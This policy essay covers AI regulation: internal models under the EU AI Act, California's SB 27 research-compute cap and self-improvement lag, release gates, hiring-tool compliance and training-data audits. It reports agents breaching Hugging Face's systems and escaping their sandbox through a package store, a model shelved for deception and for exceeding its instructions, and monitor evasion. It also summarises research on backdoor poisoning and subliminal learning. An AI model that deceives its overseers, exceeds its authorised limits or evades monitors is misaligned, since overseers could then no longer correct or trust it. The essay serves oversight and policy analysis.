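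Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Read alone, it seems to exempt everything that happened to IM1. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and developers of models with systemic risk have duties throughout that lifecycle. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile when the developer intends to sell the model, because training is then an early stage of a regulated product. If the model never leaves the company, something other than an intended sale has to trigger the duties.

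Kwon and Casper think that the EU AI Act can cover a model used only inside the company that built it. Under the Act, a system is put into service when someone supplies it "for own use", which can include a company's use of its own system. The provisions on general-purpose models mention only placing on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies normally connect an internal model to tools, files and other software before using it, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most such models would be covered. They think a separate exemption, for systems made solely for scientific research, is too narrow to cover the use of AI in developing commercial models.

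The same recital also contains an argument for the other side. It says that the duties on models should not apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, though models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, so a court would have to decide how much weight each statement carries. A very large model that writes a company's production code is probably covered, but a prototype that engineers are only training and testing probably isn't, even if the tests are dangerous.

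Coverage would matter in practice because the Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The break-in would therefore have been an easier case under the Code than under SB 53. The AI Office would know less about ordinary internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, it would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market. That seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, since if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

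Internal models also change without distinct product releases. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, though no single change seemed important enough to report. Under both the European and the Californian rules, the company largely decides which changes matter.

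### Safeguards for testing and internal work

Regulators could respond to the breach by requiring the same safeguards inside a company as outside it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. But such safeguards could interfere with testing, because a test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack.

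Monitoring doesn't have this drawback. OpenAI used monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what to look for, and later models may be better at evading them. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

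A law could make these practices mandatory. It might require isolation, monitoring and a named person with authority to stop a run, while leaving the technical methods to the company. This would slow research somewhat, but a company that has already paused reinforcement learning because of a breach would have little basis for calling that unreasonable. OpenAI did so for its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold pending more evidence that the safeguards worked.

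### A wait before a model helps to build the next

Among internal uses, many people worry most about AI research. If a model makes its developer's researchers more productive, the next model may arrive sooner and speed up the work further, a process called recursive self-improvement. A fault in one model could then affect the next, and the company would have less time between models to find the fault.

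Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to this prospect in November 2026 with an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models and companies undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access close to an employee's.
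4. Speed limits prevent "full recursive self-improvement".
5. Government and industry pace the advance of the most capable AI.

The plan includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. This is narrower than a general pause, which Amodei opposes as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, such as starting to work with embedded evaluators, and hopes to formalise these steps. A company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors, which is a good reason to require the delay by law.

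Without good monitoring, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days might end before anyone understood the problem. OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first note in Artifactory to the alarm, and it had evidence of trouble for most of that time.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would put a similar delay into law. The fullest early analysis, *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of the bill's sponsors. According to this analysis, the bill's two main restrictions would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12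 months.

The bill would cap the percentage of computing power that such a company may use for that research, including training, experiments and running AI agents, but it does not yet specify the percentage. If the cap were 40%, a company with 100,000 identical chips could use 40,000 for research and the rest for other purposes, such as serving customers. If it bought another 100,000, it could use 80,000 for research, so a cap on the share does not by itself hold back a company that is growing quickly. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the pace of progress, or a minimum amount of computing for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter, and that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving companies.

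The other restriction is a lag that starts when a model's weights last changed. During the lag, the company may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. It may still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the length of the lag blank. If it were 90 days, the company could use a model finished on 1 May for the restricted work from 30 July. If the company retrained the model on 1 June, it could not use the new version for that work until 30 August.

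The lag runs from the last change in the weights, so even a small retraining restarts it. This partly solves the problem of models that evolve continuously. New tools can also make a model more capable, but adding them does not restart the lag. The lag would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during training and evaluation, because both remain allowed.

Companies would also have to publish "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and what employees say in surveys about how much AI speeds up their work. The reports would be monthly, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The computing figures matter most for enforcement, because without them nobody outside the company could tell whether it was keeping to the cap.

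### Ways around the bill

Lifland and colleagues' main objection is that both restrictions cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They argue that training methods improve so fast that a new model below that threshold could probably outperform the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. A company could then use the smaller model for its research without waiting. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which is little for a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold. Removing it entirely would extend the lag to small experimental models that pose no particular danger, but only at companies large enough to keep track of them.

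Verification would also come late. The bill requires independent checks of the visibility reports only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the checks would begin after the period the bill is meant to slow down. If progress is slower, the delay matters less, but companies would still spend those 18 months reporting unchecked figures that determine their own limits.

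Developers could easily manipulate those figures, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose half of a company's chips do research, while the other half serve customers using less precise arithmetic that lets each chip perform twice as many operations per second. Research then uses 50% of the chips but only a third of the operations. A standard counting method set by the state would remove some of this freedom. Companies could also leave research to start-ups, which may use the newest models without a lag, and later benefit from the results.

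Even a well-drafted bill might have little time to work. Lifland and colleagues call a gain of about a year "quite optimistic". Congress could also override state laws for three years on the development of AI models, under a draft federal act described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

On a broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei's earlier statements that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code and that Claude played a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A ban using this definition would cover ordinary programming tools. On a narrow definition, recursive self-improvement begins only when AI systems do all the research without human help. A rule using this definition might come too late, and a company could avoid it by keeping one person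 to approve each step. Amodei's phrase "full recursive self-improvement" suggests some partial form is acceptable, but automation can increase a little every month without crossing an obvious line.

The definition would matter most for an outright ban. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27 depends less on the term because it restricts particular activities and amounts of computing, but it can be hard to tell which activities are restricted. After the breach, for example, OpenAI began expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. If a new model wrote such a grader, it would be both doing safety work, which the lag allows, and improving the training process, which the lag forbids. Lifland and colleagues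 find the lag's definition good but somewhat vague, and think it may need more detail to be enforceable.

A legislature could deal with such cases by allowing safety work whose results the company publishes or shows to a regulator. It could also measure how much AI speeds up research and tighten the rules as the figure rises. The employee surveys in SB 27 are a start, although employees can misjudge their own productivity and may know which answer would bring stricter limits.

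### The charge of regulatory capture

A common objection to rules like these is that they are regulatory capture, and that leading companies support them to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic already assesses its models and works with embedded evaluators. A law requiring every company to do this would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

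Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, replies that its serious restrictions apply only to the largest developers, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a good answer about the lag. A start-up that spends less than $1 billion could use the newest model for research while the company that trained it had to wait, and a large rival that was behind would have time to catch up.

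A cap on the percentage of its computing that a company may use for research favours companies with many customers, because the more computing they use to serve customers, the more they may use for research. A challenger that puts nearly all its computing into research would have to cut back sharply as soon as its spending passed $1 billion. The state could avoid this by setting the same absolute limit on research computing for every company. That limit would restrain the richest companies most, so their support for it would be better evidence of their motives than support for a percentage cap.

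## Which duties fit release, use and later changes?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained to the press that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, on staying within authorised limits and on reporting its own actions.

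Before release, a developer can prevent most harm to the public by withholding the model. After release, the developer depends on safeguards, on the businesses that build on the model, and on hearing about problems in time. A developer should therefore release a model only if it meets certain conditions.

### The release gate

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that did pass. Testers first assessed the model's capabilities and concluded that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This put it in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity, so OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests designed to get round its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help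 with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

At that rate about one request in twelve still succeeds, and an attacker can try many times. OpenAI therefore added filters, stricter limits for risky accounts, and monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task. At first it also let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can withhold a model under such a process, even to its own disadvantage. But this is one case, and no outsider had to agree. A developer short of money might have read the same test results more generously. California's SB 53 would have required OpenAI to hold Astra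 back only if the company's own published framework did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share features such as conditions for halting development and plans for outside oversight, though each company writes its own.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that would test models before release. A public tester would make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result. But it would need skilled staff and early access to the model, and slow testing could delay harmless releases.

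The standard of evidence matters as much as who applies it. The results that Kanchwala reports compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. Such comparisons are easy, but if the only rule is that each model must be about as safe as the last, safety can decline slightly with each release without anybody noticing. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, avoids this as long as the test stays difficult.

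A developer whose model fails a safety test will usually retrain it and try again, which gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 10% per test and the developer tests five equally unsafe versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. An examiner who sees only the version that passed can't tell whether it improved or was lucky. The training record should therefore include the versions that failed, and the final test should use cases that played no part in the retraining.

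After a model fails a release test, its developer can still use it internally, or retrain it and release it under another name. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report on an unreleased model, so a company could shelve a deceptive one without explaining why. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported the decision not to release it and OpenAI then confirmed the report. A legislature could require developers to file a short confidential report whenever a model fails a release test, including information on who may still use the model.

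### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's most detailed rules for finished AI systems depend on the use. The AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, education, policing and border control, and Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for systems intended for them. The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Some papers and guides still give the old dates, August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on sale when the rules begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

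In the hiring example from the first section, a software firm builds a tool on a developer's general-purpose model and sells it to a supermarket chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) work through nearly the same case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their imagined tool extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into a form that a computer can compare, scores the applicants and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 and the related documentation rules into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

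The software firm, as the system's provider, assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the hiring tool in an EU database before selling it. No outside body has to approve the tool. Since 2023, New York City, by contrast, has required an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses such a tool, though that audit covers far less than the European rules.

### Article 9 step by step

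Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management system throughout the tool's life. The firm begins by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. It can find many of these by itself, such as the risk that the tool will mark down women who took time off to raise children, misread a CV with two columns, or follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in white text.

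The supermarket can add that half of its applicants write in a second language. But neither company can see how much text in the applicants' own languages the model learned from, or whether the people who rated its answers preferred polished prose. The developer's training record should contain both facts, because they affect whether the model will underrate a good warehouse worker who writes badly.

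Next, the firm estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee. For example, a recruiter might treat a score of 71 as clearly better than 69, or use a tool meant for hiring warehouse staff to choose managers. The firm must test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

Suppose a regulator decides that a career break for childcare may reduce an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by a CV-screening tool by no more than 5%. It takes 2,000 CVs, makes a copy of each with such a break added, and runs both sets through the tool. If the tool shortlists 400 of the originals and 310 of the copies, the break has reduced the chance by 22.5%, so the tool fails.

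The firm can run this test on a rented model, but it can't tell whether the developer trained the model on similar pairs of CVs. If so, the model might treat the pairs equally and still penalise a break that an applicant describes in other words. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score was misleading for the same reason. If the training record listed such pairs, the firm would know to choose a different test.

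The firm then has to reduce the risks in the order the Act prescribes. It first removes them through design as far as technically feasible, for instance by deleting an instruction that favours unbroken employment. It then adds controls for the risks that remain, such as a notice when two scores are too close to separate. It also gives customers information and, where appropriate, training. The firm must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also consider the effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. This matters when a supermarket uses the system, because supermarkets hire many 17-year-olds, whose CVs are nearly empty.

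Once the tool is on sale, the firm must check the data it collects from customers for further risks and repeat the process. If it finds a fault in the model's weights, it can rephrase its instructions or filter the results, but it usually can't retrain a model that it rents. Article 9 allows for this by covering only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information. This keeps the duty realistic, but the firm's assessment may then leave out a risk that only the developer can reduce, and nobody else has to assess that risk for hiring in particular.

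### What the developer tells the software firm

Punzi and colleagues explain that the software firm is entitled to only a high-level subset of the technical documentation that the authorities can request. Yet the firm remains legally responsible for the finished tool.

It can make up for some of this by experimenting. With a closed model, it can remove facts from a CV one at a time and record how the score changes. With downloaded weights, it can also trace which parts of a CV influenced the score and check for new faults whenever it changes the model. Punzi and colleagues caution that even an open model is hard to interpret.

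Article 25(4) of the Act requires the software firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. A firm with a handful of engineers has little power to negotiate with a leading developer. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Since August 2026, a firm has also been able to complain to the Office if it thinks a developer's documentation falls short, Yicai reports. The complaint won't help if the developer has supplied everything on the short list but the list omits what the firm needs.

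A useful disclosure could still be brief. The firm needs to know whether training included hiring decisions or tests for bias in hiring, how well the developer tested the model in each language, which known faults remained after safety training, and when the weights will change. Those answers would reveal little to a competitor, and the firm doesn't need the training data or the exact method. If a developer considers some of the answers secret, an independent evaluator could read the full record and advise the firm on what to test.

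### Human oversight, logs and the employer's duties

The tool's design must allow a person to understand its limits, interpret its results, overrule it and stop it. The supermarket must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. In practice, they may approve whatever the tool suggests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) leaves employers to counter this danger through staff training and internal procedures.

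A recruiter can also oversee the wrong decisions. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the tool shortlists. A person has then approved everyone who gets an interview, but nobody has looked at the 480 rejections. If the tool wrongly rejected 24 of those applicants, a recruiter who also read 25 rejected applications at random would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one of the 24. At five minutes per application, the extra reading would take about two hours.

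Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The supermarket can ask the model for its reasons, but Reed and colleagues point out that a language model can give a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached the result. The supermarket would do better to tell applicants which criteria it used and have a person check the rejection against them. Information about training doesn't solve this problem, although evidence from the developer on how often the model's stated reasons proved false would help the recruiter decide how far to trust them.

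The tool must also record events automatically, and the firm and the supermarket must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A useful entry would include the application, the score, the recruiter's action, and the versions of the model and its instructions. An applicant who complains after a year might find the log gone, so the supermarket may want to keep it longer if privacy law allows. Once the developer has withdrawn the model, even a complete log isn't enough to repeat the decision. The developer would also need to keep the old weights and let investigators run them.

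The supermarket has further duties that it can fulfil alone. It must follow the firm's instructions, make sure any data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. It normally doesn't have to carry out the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance.

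An employer can also take on the software firm's duties by accident. If a store manager pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking, the supermarket has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under the Act, the supermarket may then count as the system's provider and have to carry out the whole Article 9 process. Most store managers wouldn't know this could happen, so a company policy forbidding such use is probably the practical solution.

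### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the software firm must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. Much of that data belongs to the supermarket, which knows whom it hired and how well they did the job. The software firm can compare several customers and may notice that scores fell for all of them in the same week. The model's developer can observe how thousands of firms use the model, but it doesn't know which applicants were hired.

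Developers' own monitoring is mostly for other dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. The company now monitors most external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. For GPT-6 Astra, automatic classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. An unfair ranking of warehouse workers would probably not trigger them, because the customer asked for the ranking.

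These monitors can interrupt legitimate work. When one pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task that runs through another company's software stops. The hiring tool would need to pass interrupted applications to a recruiter so that applicants aren't rejected because of the interruption.

The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 does. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination. If the supermarket finds that the tool has unlawfully rejected nearly every applicant over 55, it must immediately inform the firm and then the authorities. It must also stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk of this kind.

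The firm has at most 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, and less time after a death or a widespread breach. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. These rules work well for a fault in the firm's own software. If the cause is in the model, the firm may have to report before it knows what happened, because it needs the developer to tell it what changed.

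### From an incident back to training

Suppose the age problem began the week the developer replaced its model. The firm can return to the old version, if the developer still offers it, or add a filter. The Act doesn't require the firm to send its findings to the developer, so forty firms might each patch the same fault without the developer knowing about it. A legislature could require firms to report incidents that seem to come from the model, and require the developer to investigate them and warn its other customers.

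OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how an incident can affect later training. The company trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, and built its new test of unauthorised attacks from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI first reported a failure rate of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the later system card gave 48% on what appears to be the same test, so the company may have changed the test or how it counted failures.

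A developer that trains on every known case of a fault has none left to check whether the correction worked. With 300 complaints about age bias, it could train on 200 and keep 100 for testing. The test cases should come from different employers and occupations than the training cases. Otherwise, the developer will learn only that the model has stopped discriminating in the kinds of jobs it was trained on, such as warehouse work. The developer should record which cases it used for training and which for testing, so that a later examiner doesn't have to guess.

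### When a modifier becomes a developer

A business that retrains someone else's model may become responsible for it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the business as the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The 300-billion-parameter model from earlier sections was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

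Suppose the software firm retrains this model on 100,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. By the formula given earlier, training on these 600 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, at a computing cost of roughly $1,500. The firm would need to use about 11,000 times as much compute to count as the model's provider under the guidelines.

This spares thousands of small businesses duties suited to large developers, and a business above the threshold has to document only its own modification. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour by training on about 6,000 insecure programming answers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, training this model on all of them once would use less than a millionth of the threshold compute.

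The gap matters less for the hiring tool, because the firm is responsible for a high-risk system however little it retrains the model. It matters more when someone modifies a model for a use that isn't on the high-risk list, such as a general programming assistant. The Commission could add a behaviour test to the compute test. A modifier would repeat a standard set of safety tests and, if the results became materially worse, take on a developer's duties for the change. Small firms might need free testing software to afford this.

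### Changes agreed in advance

A change to a high-risk system can require a new assessment even if the system is not retrained. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that under the European procedure, a system that changes substantially must go through the conformity assessment again. Firms might postpone small corrections if each one counted as substantial. The EU AI Act therefore exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

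The FDA has a more developed version for medical AI, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency express authority for these plans in 2022. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks and benefits it foresees. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests. A company that sells stroke-detection software might get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, but it would have to apply again before using the software to look for tumours.

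The software firm could write a similar plan for the hiring tool. The plan might allow retraining every three months on recent applications, and commit the firm to withdrawing the new version if the childcare test showed a reduction of more than 5%. Adding video interviews would fall outside the plan. But the firm can't plan for changes to a model that somebody else controls unless the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running while the firm tests the new one. A contract could provide for 60 days of overlap.

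A general-purpose model is a harder case because it has no single accuracy score to protect and each change may affect thousands of uses, so regular review is more realistic. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in the EU and California. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will review its model reports at least every six months and revise them when further training or new integrations change a model's abilities or risks. This gives officials an updated account, but it doesn't involve the advance approval that an American maker of medical software needs.

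### Open weights

If the software firm builds on downloaded weights, the developer can't replace the model without warning. The firm can keep the version it tested, run old job applications through it again, and examine its internal activity. With a fully documented model such as Olmo 3, the firm could also search the training data for CVs and hiring advice.

A firm that runs an open model itself loses the developer's monitoring and may have nobody to contact when something goes wrong. Open models below the systemic-risk threshold are also largely exempt from the EU AI Act's documentation duties, so the firm may get good weights with almost no information about them.

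If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the release tests should cover the model with its safeguards removed. After publication, the developer could at least keep a public list of known faults and corrections, as makers of open-source software do, and the software firm would need to read it.

### Do these rules fit agents and general-purpose models?

Article 9 works best for a product with one purpose and predictable behaviour. Reed and colleagues, lawyers at Queen Mary University of London whose research Microsoft supported, argue that agents undermine both assumptions. The user sets the goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it. It can recruit other agents, change its methods as it learns more, and act on outside systems without asking. Reed and colleagues doubt that companies can keep identifying risks and devising controls in the usual way when they can't foresee what the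 system will do.

Suppose the supermarket replaces its ranking tool with an agent and tells it to fill 20 warehouse jobs. The agent might search applicants' social media, hire another agent to check references, and send rejections overnight. A list of foreseeable risks would probably omit some of these actions. If the agent handled 400 applications a day and the firm reviewed its work every three months, the agent could process 36,000 applications before anyone found a fault.

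Reed and colleagues also describe how knowledge gets lost along the supply chain. A developer may keep a weakness confidential or be unaware of it, and some faults appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but they want the law to take account of what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented.

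Fry objects to the idea of risk itself. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate how likely or serious the harm is. A company that assigns a number to such harm only appears to have measured it. Deciding which risks are acceptable is also a value judgement, and the people who bear them may have no part in it. In the hiring example, the firm decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the applicants bear it.

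These criticisms apply most strongly to a risk assessment that a company writes once and files away, and less strongly to the parts of the process that measure outcomes. Measurement can show that a career break cuts an applicant's chances by 22.5% without anyone having to predict how the model will misjudge a CV. Applicants' organisations could help choose that threshold, and Punzi and colleagues want to bring affected people and civil society groups into the next version of their questions.

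General-purpose models are also less of a problem than they seem, because a company gives them a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants, before putting them to use. The Act puts the high-risk duties on that company, which can carry out most of them if it gets the information about training that the present rules let developers withhold.

The firm can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting everything it might try. It could let the agent read applications and propose interviews, block it from social media and from hiring other agents, and require a recruiter to approve each rejection. Automatic monitoring could stop the agent if it tried anything else. Such limits can fail, as OpenAI's did when agents found a way to the internet through a package store. They also make the agent less useful, especially to an employer who wants 36,000 applications handled without a human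 decision.

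## Why is training hard to audit?

The software firm that sells the hiring tool could learn a lot from the developer's training record, but the developer writes that record, so someone independent has to check it before the firm or a regulator can rely on it. In an audit, an outside party uses information that is not public to compare a developer's claims and practices with a standard. Some difficulties, such as trade secrets and auditors who depend on their clients, also arise in finance, while others come from the way models learn.

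### More text than anyone can read

The 300-billion-parameter model from earlier sections learns from 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 570,000 years to read them all. Reinforcement learning in the same example produces another 80 trillion tokens of attempts.

Software reads faster than people. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outside investigators run its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that speed, an auditor could process the 20 trillion tokens in about 35 days. The investigators needed that capacity for a single incident, for which they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000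 worth of computing credits in six days.

METR had reservations about the results. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, far too much for three people to check. METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

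Using another company's model would have avoided that conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts to a competitor. An auditor could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers, though that model would probably be less capable.

### Why reading the data is not enough

Even an auditor who read all the training data could miss the cause of a fault. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 in the subliminal learning experiments mentioned earlier. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then tended to prefer owls too. In other experiments, misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

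van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main finding and extended it to politicians. One student, trained on numbers from an ordinary model, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. Another, trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, did so in about 78%. They also tested whether a simple statistical classifier could distinguish the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A human inspector would have had even less to go on.

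The effect is uneven, and researchers disagree about its cause. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. Cloud and colleagues observed the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a report of transfer between different architectures when the teacher produced ordinary language instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk for developers who retrain all the weights.

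Because of this dispute, an auditor needs more than a description of the data. A record that lists "10,000 synthetic number sequences" omits the most important facts: which model wrote them, what instructions it had, whether it shares a base model with the student, and how the developer fine-tuned the student. Better tools may also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies such traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data. The auditor would need the weights from before and after the fine-tuning.

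Deliberate tampering is a separate problem. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model during pre-training, though 100 were too few. The model wrote gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase and otherwise behaved normally. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

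Suppose that 250 such documents are hidden among a billion, and an inspector reads 4,000 at random, the minimum under China's standard for training data. The expected number in the sample is

4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

The inspector therefore has about one chance in a thousand of seeing even one. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about 12 million documents. At two minutes each, that would take 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work.

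A computer can search all billion training documents, and this works well if the auditor knows what to look for. Gibberish is fairly easy to spot, but a planted preference might look like ordinary opinion. Testing the finished model may not help, because the planted behaviour stays hidden until someone uses the right phrase. An auditor might do better to ask where each part of the data came from and who could have altered it.

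The finding has limits. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the 300-billion-parameter example. By the formula used earlier, that example uses about 1,800 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour. But the number of documents needed to plant the behaviour did not grow with the size of the model in their tests, so a developer can't assume that a huge dataset will dilute the problem.

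### Many stages, each with its own inputs

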